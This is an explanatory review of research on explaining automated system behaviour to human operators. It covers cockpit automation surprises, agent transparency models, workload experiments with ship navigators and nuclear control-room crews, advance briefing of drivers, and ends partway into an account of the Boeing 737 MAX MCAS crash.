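# Explaining automated system behaviour to human operators: when explanation helps and when it fails

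## What does an operator need to have explained, and when can it be explained?

People increasingly supervise machines that work for long stretches on their own. An operator is a person who supervises an automated system and can accept, correct or stop what it does. Examples include an airline pilot watching an autopilot, an air traffic controller weighing a computer's proposal for keeping two aircraft apart, a soldier directing several drones through planning software, and an office worker handing a task to an AI agent. An explanation is information about why the system acts as it does or what it is set to do next, beyond a report of the action itself. Researchers in artificial intelligence and in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment) have built and tested many kinds of explanation for operators, but they still disagree about what an explanation should contain and when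 an operator can use it.

Engineers call the operator's job supervisory control. Instead of steering, the operator sets targets, chooses how the machine will pursue them, watches the result, and steps in when something goes wrong. On an airliner, the flight management system is the computer that can fly a programmed route and altitude profile from takeoff to landing. To find out how airline pilots cope with supervisory control, Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, asked Boeing 737-300 pilots to describe times when this system had surprised them.

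One crew had programmed a descent from cruising height. Air traffic control had earlier told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000. When the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent should begin, it stayed level, even though the autopilot, automatic throttles and vertical navigation mode were all on. By the time the pilots worked out why, they had passed the descent point and their speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. The aircraft had stayed level because they had never changed the cruising altitude in the computer from 31,000 feet. When they then started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a dive at 6,000 feet a minute to get back to its planned path, which caused an alert at air traffic control and took the aircraft up to its speed limit.

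Earl Wiener, whose earlier survey Sarter and Woods followed up, had found that pilots in automated cockpits keep asking what the automation is doing, why it did that, and what it will do next. The crew in this incident could see that they were flying level. They did not know that the computer was working from the old altitude, that this kept them level, or that the computer would make up the lost time with a steep dive.

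Sarter and Woods call the missing ability mode awareness, meaning a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate the behaviour of an automated system. A mode is a setting that changes what the system does with the same input. Their gravest example is an airliner crash at Bangalore in 1990. If the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, the system also switched to a descent mode that idled the engines and ignored the programmed altitude limits. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was within that range, so he neither expected a mode change nor looked for one. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact.

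Crashes of this kind are rare, but the confusion behind them is common. About two-thirds of the pilots who answered the survey agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. The exact percentages are not reliable, because only 135 of 887 pilots replied, and those who had had problems with the automation may have been more likely to do so. However, the researchers saw the same difficulties when they observed simulator training.

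*Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the general pattern behind automation surprises, in which the automation's action, or its failure to act, catches the crew off guard. The risk is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding command, the crew has gaps in its knowledge of how the system works, and the displays give weak feedback about what the system is doing and will do. Crews usually notice their misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd rather than from their displays, and by then they may have little time to recover.

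### What goes on in the operator's head

The crew that missed its descent had a faulty mental model, in which the aircraft would descend when it reached the marked point. A mental model is an operator's working picture of how the system behaves and why. A good one lets the operator work out what a display does not show.

Situation awareness is shorter-lived than a mental model. It consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used account treats these as stages, each building on the one before. An operator with an excellent mental model can still have poor situation awareness, for instance after looking away for a minute. Good situation awareness is harder to sustain with a poor mental model, because the operator uses the model both to understand what is happening and to foresee what comes next.

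Workload is the demand that tasks place on an operator's attention and effort. Reading an explanation adds to it, and may add most when the operator is busiest.

Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides how far people rely on automation that is too complex to understand completely. Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand, rather than simply trying to raise trust. An explanation that shows that a system is weak should lower the operator's trust in it.

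### Transparency is not quite the same thing as explanation

Transparency is the degree to which an operator can see a system's goals, reasoning and expected results, usually on a display. It is a property of the whole interface, whereas an explanation is a particular piece of information. An explanation can reach the operator through a display, a briefing, a spoken message or a written report.

Researchers define transparency and explainability differently enough to cause confusion. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American expert committee's review of the research, distinguishes them by time: display transparency gives a real-time view of what the system is doing, while explainability covers the reasoning behind a past action or recommendation. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, a study of air traffic controllers, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) use transparency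 to mean showing what the system does and how it works inside, and explainability to mean showing why it did one thing and not another. They point out that either can exist without the other. A tool that displays the workings of a neural network is transparent, even though no controller could follow them. A tool that reports two flight paths converging at 30,000 feet in five minutes explains its warning without revealing its internal logic.

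Some engineers use "transparent" for the opposite idea. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, distinguish seeing into the automation from seeing through it. In network design and remote control, a transparent technology works so smoothly that the user forgets it is there. They apply this distinction to the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. In their reading, the developers of MCAS, an automatic function on that aircraft, deliberately designed it for pilots to see through. Operators have no reason to ask about such a function until it misbehaves.

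Anyone comparing experiments therefore has to check what participants were shown rather than rely on the label. For example, a European project called ARTIMATION showed controllers three displays of increasing detail and described them as levels of explanation. Fennedy and colleagues think the displays were closer to levels of transparency, since each revealed more but did not guarantee that the controllers understood more.

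### Three levels of information

The most widely used scheme for describing what is on a screen is the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, from the US Army Research Laboratory. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) asked what a display would have to contain to support each of Endsley's stages. An "agent" here is any automated system that pursues goals with some independence. One of their examples is planning software that assigns tasks to several unmanned vehicles. Suppose the operator of such a planner asks for pictures of a bridge.

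At the first level, the display shows the system's goals, current state and proposed actions. The operator sees the goal of photographing the bridge, the drone the planner has picked, its route on a map, and its fuel, speed and altitude. The operator may well object at this point because another drone is closer.

The second level adds the reasoning, including the constraints that shaped the plan. Here the reason is that the closer drone has no suitable camera. Chen and colleagues describe a design that conveys this without words. A larger icon means the vehicle could arrive sooner, and a more opaque icon means its equipment fits the task better.

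The third level covers expected outcomes and the uncertainty around them, such as how long the job will take and how likely it is to succeed. If the latest weather report is several hours old, the display should show that, because the operator may know that the weather has since changed and that a different route would be better.

Unlike with Endsley's stages, an operator does not always need every level. Someone pressed for time might decide well enough from the proposed action and its likely outcome, without the reasoning. The levels also include information that does not explain anything by itself, such as a drone's current altitude. The operator needs the goal, the reasons and the forecast to learn why the system chose this plan and what it is set to do.

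The model is useful as a vocabulary, because "the display added level 2" is much more specific than "the display was more transparent", but it is not an established theory of what helps. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed its supporters' experiments and found that designers sorted information into the levels inconsistently, between interfaces and even within a single one. Performance sometimes improved with each added level and sometimes did not, and the effects on situation awareness were small or absent. They judged it premature to call the model validated.

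### Before, during and after

An explanation of an action or mission can come before it (advance), during it (concurrent), or after it (retrospective).

An explanation given "before" may precede a single action, which may last seconds, or a whole mission, which may last hours, so the same message can fall under different headings on the two scales. For example, a self-driving car might announce a lane change, with the reason, seven seconds ahead. The announcement precedes the action but comes in the middle of the trip, so the person in the car has seven seconds to take it in while watching the road or doing something else. A briefing the evening before also counts as "before", but it puts the person under no such pressure.

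| Explanation | Relative to the action | Relative to the mission |
|---|---|---|
| Briefing before takeoff on what can stop a programmed descent | Advance | Advance |
| Notice seven seconds before a car changes lanes | Advance | Concurrent |
| Reason on the display while a drone is diverting | Concurrent | Concurrent |
| Message just after an evasive turn, with the flight still going on | Retrospective | Concurrent |
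| Debriefing after landing | Retrospective | Retrospective |

Two experiments that both report success with explaining "beforehand" may have tested quite different things. The table's headings also don't show that the explanations in the middle rows all compete with the operator's other work, regardless of when they come relative to the action.

Systems decide before they act. The National Academies committee describes explanations as generally backward-looking, but adds in a footnote that an explanation can follow a decision and still reach the person with the action or before it. For example, when the operator sees the planner's reasons for choosing a drone, the software has already made its choice, but no drone has moved and the operator can still refuse.

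The 737 crew could have received an explanation before, during or after the flight. Their training could have covered how the descent depended on the stored cruising altitude. A message could have appeared when they levelled off at 29,000 feet, or at the descent point, showing that the computer still held the old figure. An instructor could have gone through the incident with them afterwards. The message would have saved that descent, provided they noticed it. The training might have spared them several other surprises too, if they remembered it at the right moment. The debriefing could only have helped on later flights.

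The best time to give operators an explanation is still disputed. According to the National Academies, some argue that operators will need more information in real time as systems learn and change, because a mental model formed in training will soon be out of date. Others argue that operators in demanding military settings have no attention to spare, so most explaining must happen in planning, in training or in reviews afterwards. The National Academies committee thought that in fast-moving situations, explanations mainly improve the operator's mental model for next time, while immediate decisions depend on the real-time display. It asked for research to determine which information operators should get at which time. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency includes "appropriate timing" in its definition of explainability.

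### What an explanation is supposed to improve

The dispute about timing is hard to settle partly because an explanation can serve several purposes. It may help operators understand why the system acted, predict what it will do next, or match their trust to its reliability. It may also help them accept good advice and reject bad advice, which matters most for safety; failing to reject bad advice is called overreliance. A designer may also want an explanation to speed up decisions or teach operators to cope better next time without help. Some purposes have little to do with the decision at hand. Fennedy and colleagues presented eight air traffic controllers with eleven possible goals, including writing a report and justifying an action to a supervisor.

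An explanation's success at one of these jobs is poor evidence that it will succeed at another. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review of three military research programmes, describes an experiment in which people guided a convoy of robotic vehicles while a software agent recommended route changes. One version of the agent gave only the recommendation, a second added the reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also gave the age of that information. When participants knew little about the alternative route, they made the best choices with the second version and were least likely to accept its recommendations uncritically. They chose worse with the other two versions but reported trusting the agent more, so selecting a design by trust alone would have meant selecting a worse one.

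Showing operators more information can also improve their decisions but slow them down. The same review reports two experiments on planning software for unmanned vehicles, run with college students. In both, participants made their best decisions with the fullest display. In the first, the extra information did not slow them down, but in the second, which used a slightly different interface, they took longer as the information increased. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the job. A few more seconds may not matter to someone choosing a patrol route, but may matter a great deal to a pilot on final approach.

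Operators can act correctly without understanding the automation, which can mislead experimenters. Sarter and Woods had twenty airline pilots abort a takeoff in a simulator, and 65% of them did not realise that the automatic throttle was controlling the engines. A few of those pilots could correctly describe the active modes in the debriefing, so they had the knowledge but had failed to use it. Only four of the twenty managed the automation entirely correctly, and one of them said that he had been following standard procedure and had not understood what the automation was doing.

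## Can an operator take in an explanation while the system is acting?

An explanation given while the system is acting has to compete with the operator's other work. In *Delegation and transparency* (2014), the human factors researcher Christopher Miller objected on this basis that automation cannot save people any mental effort if they have to be aware of everything it is doing and why.

Organisations usually bring in automation because people have too much to do, or so that one person can do more in the same time. Reading and understanding a system's reasons takes attention away from the rest of the situation or from other tasks, and a busy operator has the least attention to spare. Operators are often busiest when something has gone wrong, which is also when they most need to know why the system is behaving as it is. If the system explains itself while it is acting, an operator in that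 position will take in part of the explanation at best, and at worst can be dangerously distracted by it.

Sometimes an explanation cannot reach the operator in time. A drone flying through radio jamming, or a deep-space probe whose signals arrive late, has to act before anyone can read its explanation.

Miller would still give operators explanations, but he would move much of the explaining to quieter periods before and after the action. His model is a manager who agrees on the task with human staff beforehand and then mostly needs to hear about departures from the plan.

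The objection overlooks the workload that comes from not understanding the system. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes a sudden rise in workload when something unexpected happens and the operator cannot make sense of the automation's behaviour. The 737 crew whose aircraft would not descend lost 90 knots of airspeed while they tried to work out why. A short message about the stored altitude would have taken some of their attention, but probably much less than working out the problem did. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether concurrent explanation raises workload on balance.

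### What seventeen experiments found

In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) searched two decades of peer-reviewed research for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. Of the 1,714 articles they found, only 17 met their criteria, the oldest from 2014. About half had military settings, mostly involving drones or support for ground troops.

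Only two of the 17 studies found that transparency raised workload. In one, participants watched a robotic squad member, and eye-tracking showed that their gaze rested longer on the display when it included more of the robot's motives, forecasts and uncertainty. In the other, participants supervising a robot on a course rated their workload higher, mainly on a scale for physical demand. The experimenters suspected that people had counted the extra reading as physical effort. In the other studies, workload stayed level or fell.

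Some of the falls in workload make sense given what the system told people. In one pair of experiments, drones sent the operator messages about what they could and could not manage alone, such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can follow my flight path". Operators who received this information reported lower workload. In another experiment, workload fell when an automated wingman said it would support the pilot and correct the pilot's errors. Messages like these take a moment to read, but they tell people which tasks they can stop worrying about.

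The results also depended on the operator's job. In six experiments, participants judged proposals from the system, such as which vehicle to send or how to keep two aircraft apart. None found a change in workload, and several found that participants became better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones. One experiment found slower responses, two found faster ones and another found no difference.

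The two experiments described earlier on planning software for unmanned vehicles belong in this group. In the first, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, 2016) also found no rise in workload. They contrasted this with previous research, in which the benefits had come with more workload and longer response times.

In another five experiments, participants supervised a system and stepped in when necessary. Most of these also favoured transparency, but one exception, set in a nuclear control room, is important to Miller's argument. In the last six, participants watched the automation but could not control it, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether an explanation helps or hinders someone who has to act.

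The 17 experiments have limits as an answer to Miller. Twelve used people with no expertise in the work, typically university students or members of the local community. Only five measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, which is needed to see whether a gain in one came with a loss in another. Samples ranged from 10 to 176 people.

Many researchers measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which people rate how demanding they found a task. Miller considers such ratings coarse and points out that researchers have rarely studied workload when operators are overloaded and short of time. A single rating for a long session could easily miss twenty seconds in which the operator could not keep up. Physical measures might catch this, but their results have been mixed. Of the two experiments in the review that timed how long people's eyes rested on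 the display, one found an increase and the other did not. An earlier review of five experiments found a possible increase in workload in only one, based on changes in pupil size.

### Ship navigators and a collision-avoidance system

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, then asked 34 professional ship navigators to interpret the display of an automatic system for avoiding collisions and groundings. The maritime industry expects people in control centres on land to supervise such systems, but that job hardly exists yet, so the navigators took the supervisors' place in the study.

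In *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance* (2023), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues reasoned that a supervisor first needs to know whether the system can avoid the collision. The first layer they put on the radar picture therefore shows the system's decision and planned moves. In their example, where two ships meet head-on, it shows the automated ship's intended track for the next 18 minutes, a turn of 12 degrees to starboard and the letters "GW", meaning that the ship will give way.

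The second layer adds the reasoning. It uses red for the ship on a collision course and orange for another ship that the system has to allow for, and it marks where there is room to manoeuvre. The third layer adds the information the system is working from: every vessel it has detected, how it has classified each one, and the state of its sensors. The designers expected that showing everything at once would probably overload the supervisor.

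The experiment used four levels of transparency, which differed in the amount and kinds of this information they showed. It included 16 traffic situations at two levels of complexity. In the design work, a situation counted as complex if an obstacle such as a buoy limited where the ship could turn.

More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their workload. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and what it planned to do. Transparency cancelled the negative effect of complex traffic on the navigators' understanding of why the system was acting as it was, but complex traffic made the other results worse at every level of transparency.

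The navigators took longer with the extra information, but it did not overload them as the designers had feared. Taking longer may even be why they did not find the work harder, since people who set their own pace can slow down to absorb more reading. Someone with a deadline cannot do that, and van de Merwe and colleagues warn developers to take care with such displays where time is critical. Interpreting the display was also the navigators' task, whereas a supervisor in a real control centre might have to do it while dealing with other ships, radio calls and alarms.

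*Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues, 2024) reports another maritime experiment, with a less favourable result. Adding layers did not improve situation awareness evenly across its three levels. Participants preferred the layers that helped them foresee what would happen. They also tended towards passive decision-making, which raises the separate problem of people simply agreeing with the system.

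### Nuclear control rooms

The most realistic evidence comes from three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full simulation of a nuclear power plant (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019, *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*).

The first two experiments dealt with component-level automation: interlocks that block an action when it would be dangerous, controllers that regulate variables such as temperature or pressure, and programs that switch a group of components on or off in a fixed order. These devices can affect the plant without the crew seeing why. In the transparent versions, the screen showed automatic activity next to the component concerned. Crews also had dedicated displays for examining controllers and programs more closely, and received spoken and written messages about what the automation was doing.

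Transparency made operators' tasks seem less complex and helped them respond faster to disturbances, notice more deviations in the plant and achieve more of their goals. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, where it depended on what the spoken messages contained. Operators who heard what equipment had failed and why rated their awareness higher than those who heard only what had failed or heard nothing, even though they had more to listen to.

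In the third experiment, the automation took over the operators' procedures and ran the plant from a cold start to 50% reactor power. According to Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the crews' role was to support the automation when something failed, and they had no experience of automation that controlled a whole plant. The transparent version added displays showing which part of a sequence the automation was carrying out, what it had already done, what it would do next and any alerts.

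This time, the extra displays did not measurably change the crews' situation awareness or workload, or help them meet their goals. Crews with the displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked information less often than crews without them.

That result is close to what Miller's objection predicts. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the crews may have lacked the capacity to monitor the plant and the automation at the same time, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. Skraaning and colleagues cite the experiment as showing that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks.

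The crews missed things in the plant even though their workload scores showed no sign of trouble. If extra information can pull attention away from the main task without making people feel busier, "no increase in workload" in other experiments does not rule out the harm Miller describes. Researchers would have to check what the participants overlooked, and in many of the experiments they did not.

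The third experiment's result has several possible explanations. Putting the information on separate displays may have caused the problem, although the two successful experiments also included some separate displays. Other possible causes are the amount of information and the crews' unfamiliarity with the automation. The experimenters also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity, which makes it harder to isolate a single cause. Jamieson and Skraaning checked the records for signs that such capable automation had led the crews to lose track of the plant, but did not find the decline in performance they had expected.

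Skraaning and Jamieson consider transparency a promising remedy for hidden effects at the component level, but advise caution in extending it to automation that acts as an agent. This is a difficulty for designers of newer systems, because the behaviour of agents that plan and carry out long sequences of actions most needs explaining.

### Adding a deadline

A more direct test of the objection would vary both how much time operators have and what they see. For example, it might give them either 25 or 12 seconds to judge a system's advice, and show only some of them the system's reasons.

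If the reasons still made judgements more accurate at 12 seconds, that would count against an extreme version of Miller's view, that people under time pressure can gain nothing from reasons. If the shorter deadline reduced accuracy as much with the reasons as without them, that would suggest that a better display does not make up for a shortage of time.

Even with only 12 seconds to make a decision, an operator would know that it was coming and where to look, and could give it their full attention. The crew at Bangalore were apparently not looking for a mode change at all. An experiment with a short deadline would show how fast people can read and use an explanation they are expecting, but less about whether they would notice one in an emergency.

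### Why two meta-analyses disagree

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments to estimate an average effect. Van de Merwe and colleagues could not do this with their 17 experiments because the statistics were reported too differently and some experiments gave hardly any. Others who tried got conflicting results. Sargent, Walters and Wickens, in *Meta-analysis Qualifying and Quantifying the Benefits of Automation Transparency* (2023), concluded in favour of transparency. Rajabiyazdi, from the research group led by Skraaning and Jamieson, could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average.

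These conclusions are less contradictory than they sound. Failing to establish an average benefit does not show that there is none. If transparency helps in some settings and hurts in others, as it did in the nuclear experiments, the average effect will be uncertain even though the individual effects are real. Leaving out one or two experiments could then change the overall conclusion.

The choice of experiments could therefore explain part of the disagreement. Van de Merwe and colleagues read 59 articles in full and rejected 42. They excluded technical reports, book chapters and experiments that measured only trust or acceptance. A team with different rules would collect different experiments. If researchers publish successes faster than failures, a collection limited to journals will also look more favourable than one that includes unpublished reports. A meta-analyst also has to decide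 what to do with experiments that omit the necessary numbers. Dropping them could skew the average if authors tend to give fewer details about effects they did not find.

The measured benefit of transparency also depends on which displays the analyst compares. Most of the experiments tested several displays, each containing more information than the last. In the robotic convoy experiment, for instance, transparency has a clear benefit if the analyst compares the bare recommendation with the version that added a reason, but much less if the comparison is with the fullest version.

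Whether transparency improves performance also depends on how performance is measured. The navigators understood the situation better but took longer to do so, which would count as a success for understanding, a failure for speed, and perhaps little effect if the two were averaged. Even two measures of the same concept can give different results in one experiment. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an experiment on helicopters and drones working together in which transparency improved situation awareness when experimenters questioned participants about the situation, but not when participants rated their own awareness. People's ratings may reflect how confident they feel more than how much they know.

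So an average over all these experiments is not much use to a designer, even if the analysts could agree on it, because it mixes students with nuclear operators, and judging a proposal with running a plant. It is more useful to know when the effect changes, and the experiments agree on this to some extent. Operators weighing a specific proposal usually benefit from seeing the reasons for it. The benefit is much less certain when they have to keep track of both a process and the agent controlling it.

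### How much of the objection survives

Most experiments that tested whether reading a system's reasons adds to the operator's workload found no increase, and a few found a decrease. Designers therefore have no good grounds for assuming that every added reason adds to workload.

The underlying claim that explanations take attention has held up better. Explanations slowed the navigators' comprehension, led people to look longer at the robot's display, and probably also caused operators in the nuclear control room to miss deviations. Whether this does any harm depends on what else needed the operator's attention. The delay may well be harmless for a navigator whose planned track runs 18 minutes ahead.

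Researchers have hardly tested the case Miller cares about most, an operator who already has more to do than they can manage. A good test would give trained operators several tasks at once and make the automation fail while they were busy. It would record, during the busiest moments, both what they missed and how they felt. The third nuclear experiment had some of these features, and it was the one in which transparency backfired. That is suggestive, but it is a single experiment in which several things changed at once.

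Silence is sometimes right, but the objection doesn't justify it for automation in general. Skraaning and colleagues give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without telling the driver and saves thousands of lives a year. They also suggest, while admitting there is little documentation, that the designers of MCAS, the hidden function on the Boeing 737 MAX, may have worried about giving pilots too many indications. When a faulty sensor made MCAS push the nose down, the pilots had no way to tell what was causing it. The design then demanded far more of their attention than it could have saved on ordinary flights.

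The point about lost communication still stands, because no experiment on displays could test it. If a drone changes course after jamming cuts its link, the explanation can't reach the operator, however well the display is designed. The operator has to work from what they knew before then.

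## What can be explained before the system starts?

Displaced transparency is Miller's 2018 term for moving explanation out of the busy period. The explanation can come before the action, as training, briefing or joint planning anywhere from minutes to years ahead, or after it, as a debriefing. One argument for explaining beforehand is that an operator who has gone over the plan can often work out what a drone is doing even after its radio link fails.

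Operators could learn much of what the three-level SAT model puts on a display before the system starts. They can set or approve the goal before the mission. Training can cover the reasons, such as the constraints and priorities the software uses to choose between routes. It can also cover part of the third level, including the conditions in which the system tends to fail and how often it has failed before. But nobody can brief an operator on facts that don't exist yet, such as how much fuel will be left at the halfway point or whether the sensors will find anything.

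### A reconnaissance flight with hardly any messages

Miller illustrates the proposal with a hypothetical military reconnaissance mission flown by a drone. The plan gives the drone one hour to reach the search area and another to search it. At the two-hour mark, if the drone has found a target, it stays for another hour to monitor it. Otherwise, it flies to its exit point.

Forty-five minutes after the start, the supervisor has received no messages. From the plan, they still know that the drone is on its way to the search area, roughly where it is, why it is flying there, and that it will start searching in 15 minutes. The plan has therefore given them some information at all three levels of the SAT model.

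A single report during the search then settles the following hour:

| Time into the mission | Message | What the supervisor can work out |
|---|---|---|
| 0:45 | None | The drone is approaching the search area and will start searching at 1:00 |
| 1:20 | "Target found" | It will monitor the target from 2:00 to 3:00 |
| 2:10 | "Monitoring" | It found a target during the search |
| 2:10 | None since takeoff | It found nothing and is leaving, provided that its radio works |

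Miller uses an imagined observer to show how much understanding events depends on knowing the plan. The observer can see everything that happens but knows nothing about the mission, so they would notice a headwind but could not say what it meant for the drone. A supervisor who knew the plan would need only the word "headwind" to work out that the drone would arrive late.

Once the supervisor knows the plan, the drone mainly has to report departures from it, perhaps with an occasional confirmation that all is well. The plan is useful even when the drone can no longer carry it out. If a fuel leak rules out an hour of monitoring, the supervisor already knows roughly where the drone is, how far it has to fly home and that it will have to abandon the target. The plan also helps the supervisor ask more precise questions. A supervisor who missed the report of a target and asks "Why are you monitoring?"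 is asking for the one fact they lack.

The weakness of this approach is that a silent drone looks the same to the supervisor at 45 minutes whether it is on schedule or crashed after 20. Miller accepts that the supervisor's picture can be wrong when communication fails. Where a communication link exists, this is a good reason to keep the occasional confirmations, since without them the supervisor cannot tell whether a silent drone has nothing to report or is unable to report.

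Reporting only deviations also works only if the operator expects what the software is set to do. The 737 crew whose aircraft stayed level expected a descent, but staying level matched the computer's settings. Software that reported only deviations from those settings would have reported nothing during that incident.

### Miller's predictions, and how far anyone has tested them

Miller derived four predictions from his proposal. First, people whose mental model matches the system's should need less time, effort and communication to reach the same situation awareness. Second, moving information out of the busy period should improve situation awareness and lower workload, even when messages are restricted. Third, people who have matched their models beforehand should better predict what the system will do in unplanned situations. Fourth, debriefings should bring similar gains on later missions.

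Miller had not tested any of them, but he suggested a simple experiment in which a person sends a robot to fetch a medical kit from one of several rooms off a long corridor. The experimenter could tell the person the wrong room for the kit, or give the robot the wrong location for where the person would be. Correcting these errors before the robot set off should make its route easier to predict. Miller also left open how much planning is worthwhile, since time spent on contingencies that never arise is wasted.

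Four years later, Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships*, noted that researchers had shown benefits from transparency during a task but had not evaluated it in the other phases. Barber's team was working on a US Air Force system that proposes ways to stop small hostile drones. The system may act on its own under some conditions, which can confuse operators who do not know those conditions. A briefing could cover the rules of engagement that determine which actions the system may take and in which zones around a base.

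Barber and colleagues proposed an experiment with six groups and four phases: training, briefing, the task itself and debriefing. One group would get transparency in every phase and one in none. Each of the other four would get it in all but one phase.

The most important comparison for Miller is between the group that has transparency throughout and the group that lacks it only during the task. If the two did equally well, operators could do without the extra information at their busiest moments. The design is less suited to measuring the value of a briefing alone, because no group gets transparency only in the briefing. If training and briefing convey much of the same information, leaving out either one would make little difference, and both could look useless.

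Barber and colleagues point out that the design also has a practical difficulty. Operators need some information about goals and progress to do the task at all, so experimenters cannot withhold it from one group without making the task harder. Barber and colleagues therefore suggest varying what operators learn about the principles on which the software works.

*The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested part of the proposal in an experiment where 82 people accompanied a four-legged robot on a virtual military mission. Participants studied the route on a map and in a video, then practised it with the robot, crossing a river by a bridge. The instructions stressed keeping to the plan, because a helicopter would drop supplies at a fixed time. On the actual mission, the robot turned off the route towards the riverbed, which was not yet in sight. For half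 the participants, it did so silently. The others heard regular spoken updates, including one explaining that the river had dried up and that this route was faster.

Trust fell in the silent group but held steady in the group that heard the reason. Just after the turn, their trust ratings differed by 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. The updates did not raise participants' ratings of their workload. Trust had not differed between the groups in the practice mission, where the robot kept to the route, even though one group was already getting routine updates such as "approaching bridge". This fits Miller's view that people who know the plan mostly need to hear about departures from it.

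The experiment only partly supports him, because it measured trust rather than whether people could predict the robot's behaviour. For half the participants, the new route ended in quicksand and the mission failed. Until they learned of the failure, the explanation kept their trust as steady as that of the participants whose route worked. An operator who could have stopped the robot might have done better to trust it less.

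Miller cites older evidence from human teams. In 1999, Elliot Entin and Daniel Serfaty reported on teams trained to change how they coordinated when work became stressful. The teams learned to rely more on anticipating their colleagues' needs and less on explicit requests and replies, and they performed better than teams without this training. Miller's explanation is that people who have trained together interpret events in the same way, so a few words are enough.

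A machine may not be able to replace a human colleague in such a team, because a person can notice hesitation or an odd tone of voice and offer more detail without being asked. A later experiment with a simulated drone came a little closer to automation by having one member of each three-person team play an autonomous agent. Coordination training again increased the amount of information that teams volunteered relative to the amount they requested. But the agent was still a person, so the experiment does not show that software can judge what to leave unsaid.

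### Telling drivers what their car cannot do

The best evidence on advance explanation comes from drivers, most of whom get far less training than pilots. Much of it concerns adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down to keep a distance from the car ahead. Its sensors do not work reliably in every situation, so drivers sometimes have to take over.

A short explanation can affect how people drive. The AAA Foundation, an American road safety organisation, studied 78 experienced drivers and found that a little information about what the system does and where it fails made a large difference to their mental models. Drivers with weaker models responded later in some situations and got closer to the hazard as a result.

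The psychologist Matthias Beggiato examined how long such effects last in his dissertation, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, part of which he published with Josef Krems. He divided 51 people into three groups. The first read a correct description of adaptive cruise control, the second read one that left out the system's problems, and the third read one that warned of additional problems that never happened. Everyone then used the same system to drive the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times over six weeks.

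With experience, the mental models of the wrongly informed drivers gradually moved towards those of the correctly informed group. Trust declined among the drivers given the idealised description as they met problems that nobody had mentioned, and it did not recover. Trust rose steadily in the correctly informed group, although they met the same problems. It also rose among the drivers given too many warnings, but from a lower starting point.

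Beggiato also measured something closer to safety by giving the drivers a visual task to do while driving. He reasoned that drivers who expected trouble would put the task aside and watch the road. Correctly informed drivers did this as a difficult situation developed. Drivers who had not read about the limits did it only after meeting the problem once, and on a real road that first encounter could be a collision.

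However, the problems that never happened soon began to drop out of the mental models of drivers who had been given too many warnings, and by the second drive these drivers were less watchful for them. Beggiato found the same effect in a study on real roads. Fifteen newcomers to adaptive cruise control read the owner's manual and then drove the same route ten times in two months. Their learning levelled off after the fifth drive, or about three and a half hours at the wheel, but the limits they had read about and never met tended to disappear from their mental models.

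This is a problem for anyone who relies on training, because the failures operators most need to remember are often ones they hardly ever see. After months of normal operation, they may conclude that the warning was unnecessary. Beggiato recommends periodic reminders, for example on the car's own display. Airlines similarly bring pilots back to the simulator to practise rare emergencies.

Two simulator experiments in Germany studied highly automated driving, in which the car steers and overtakes while the driver can attend to something else. In the second experiment, some drivers learned beforehand that glare from a large white surface, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over and stop. They also experienced such a stop during practice. The others heard only that the car would enter a safe mode if something went wrong.

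When the car unexpectedly pulled over during the main drive, trust fell from 5.6 to 5.1 on a seven-point scale among drivers who had heard only about the safe mode, but it had recovered by the next measurement. Among drivers who had been told about the weakness, the drop was too small to be statistically significant. Being told had not significantly lowered their trust before the drive either, so the manufacturer would have lost little trust by disclosing the weakness.

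Steady trust seems reasonable here, since the prepared drivers had learned nothing new about the car from the stop. But each group had only 11 to 13 people, and the prepared drivers had received both an explanation and practice, so the effects of the two can't be separated. These drivers may have stayed calm because they had already sat through a stop.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal tail surface to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. The sensor was giving false readings, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Neither the flight manuals nor the pilots' training had described MCAS.

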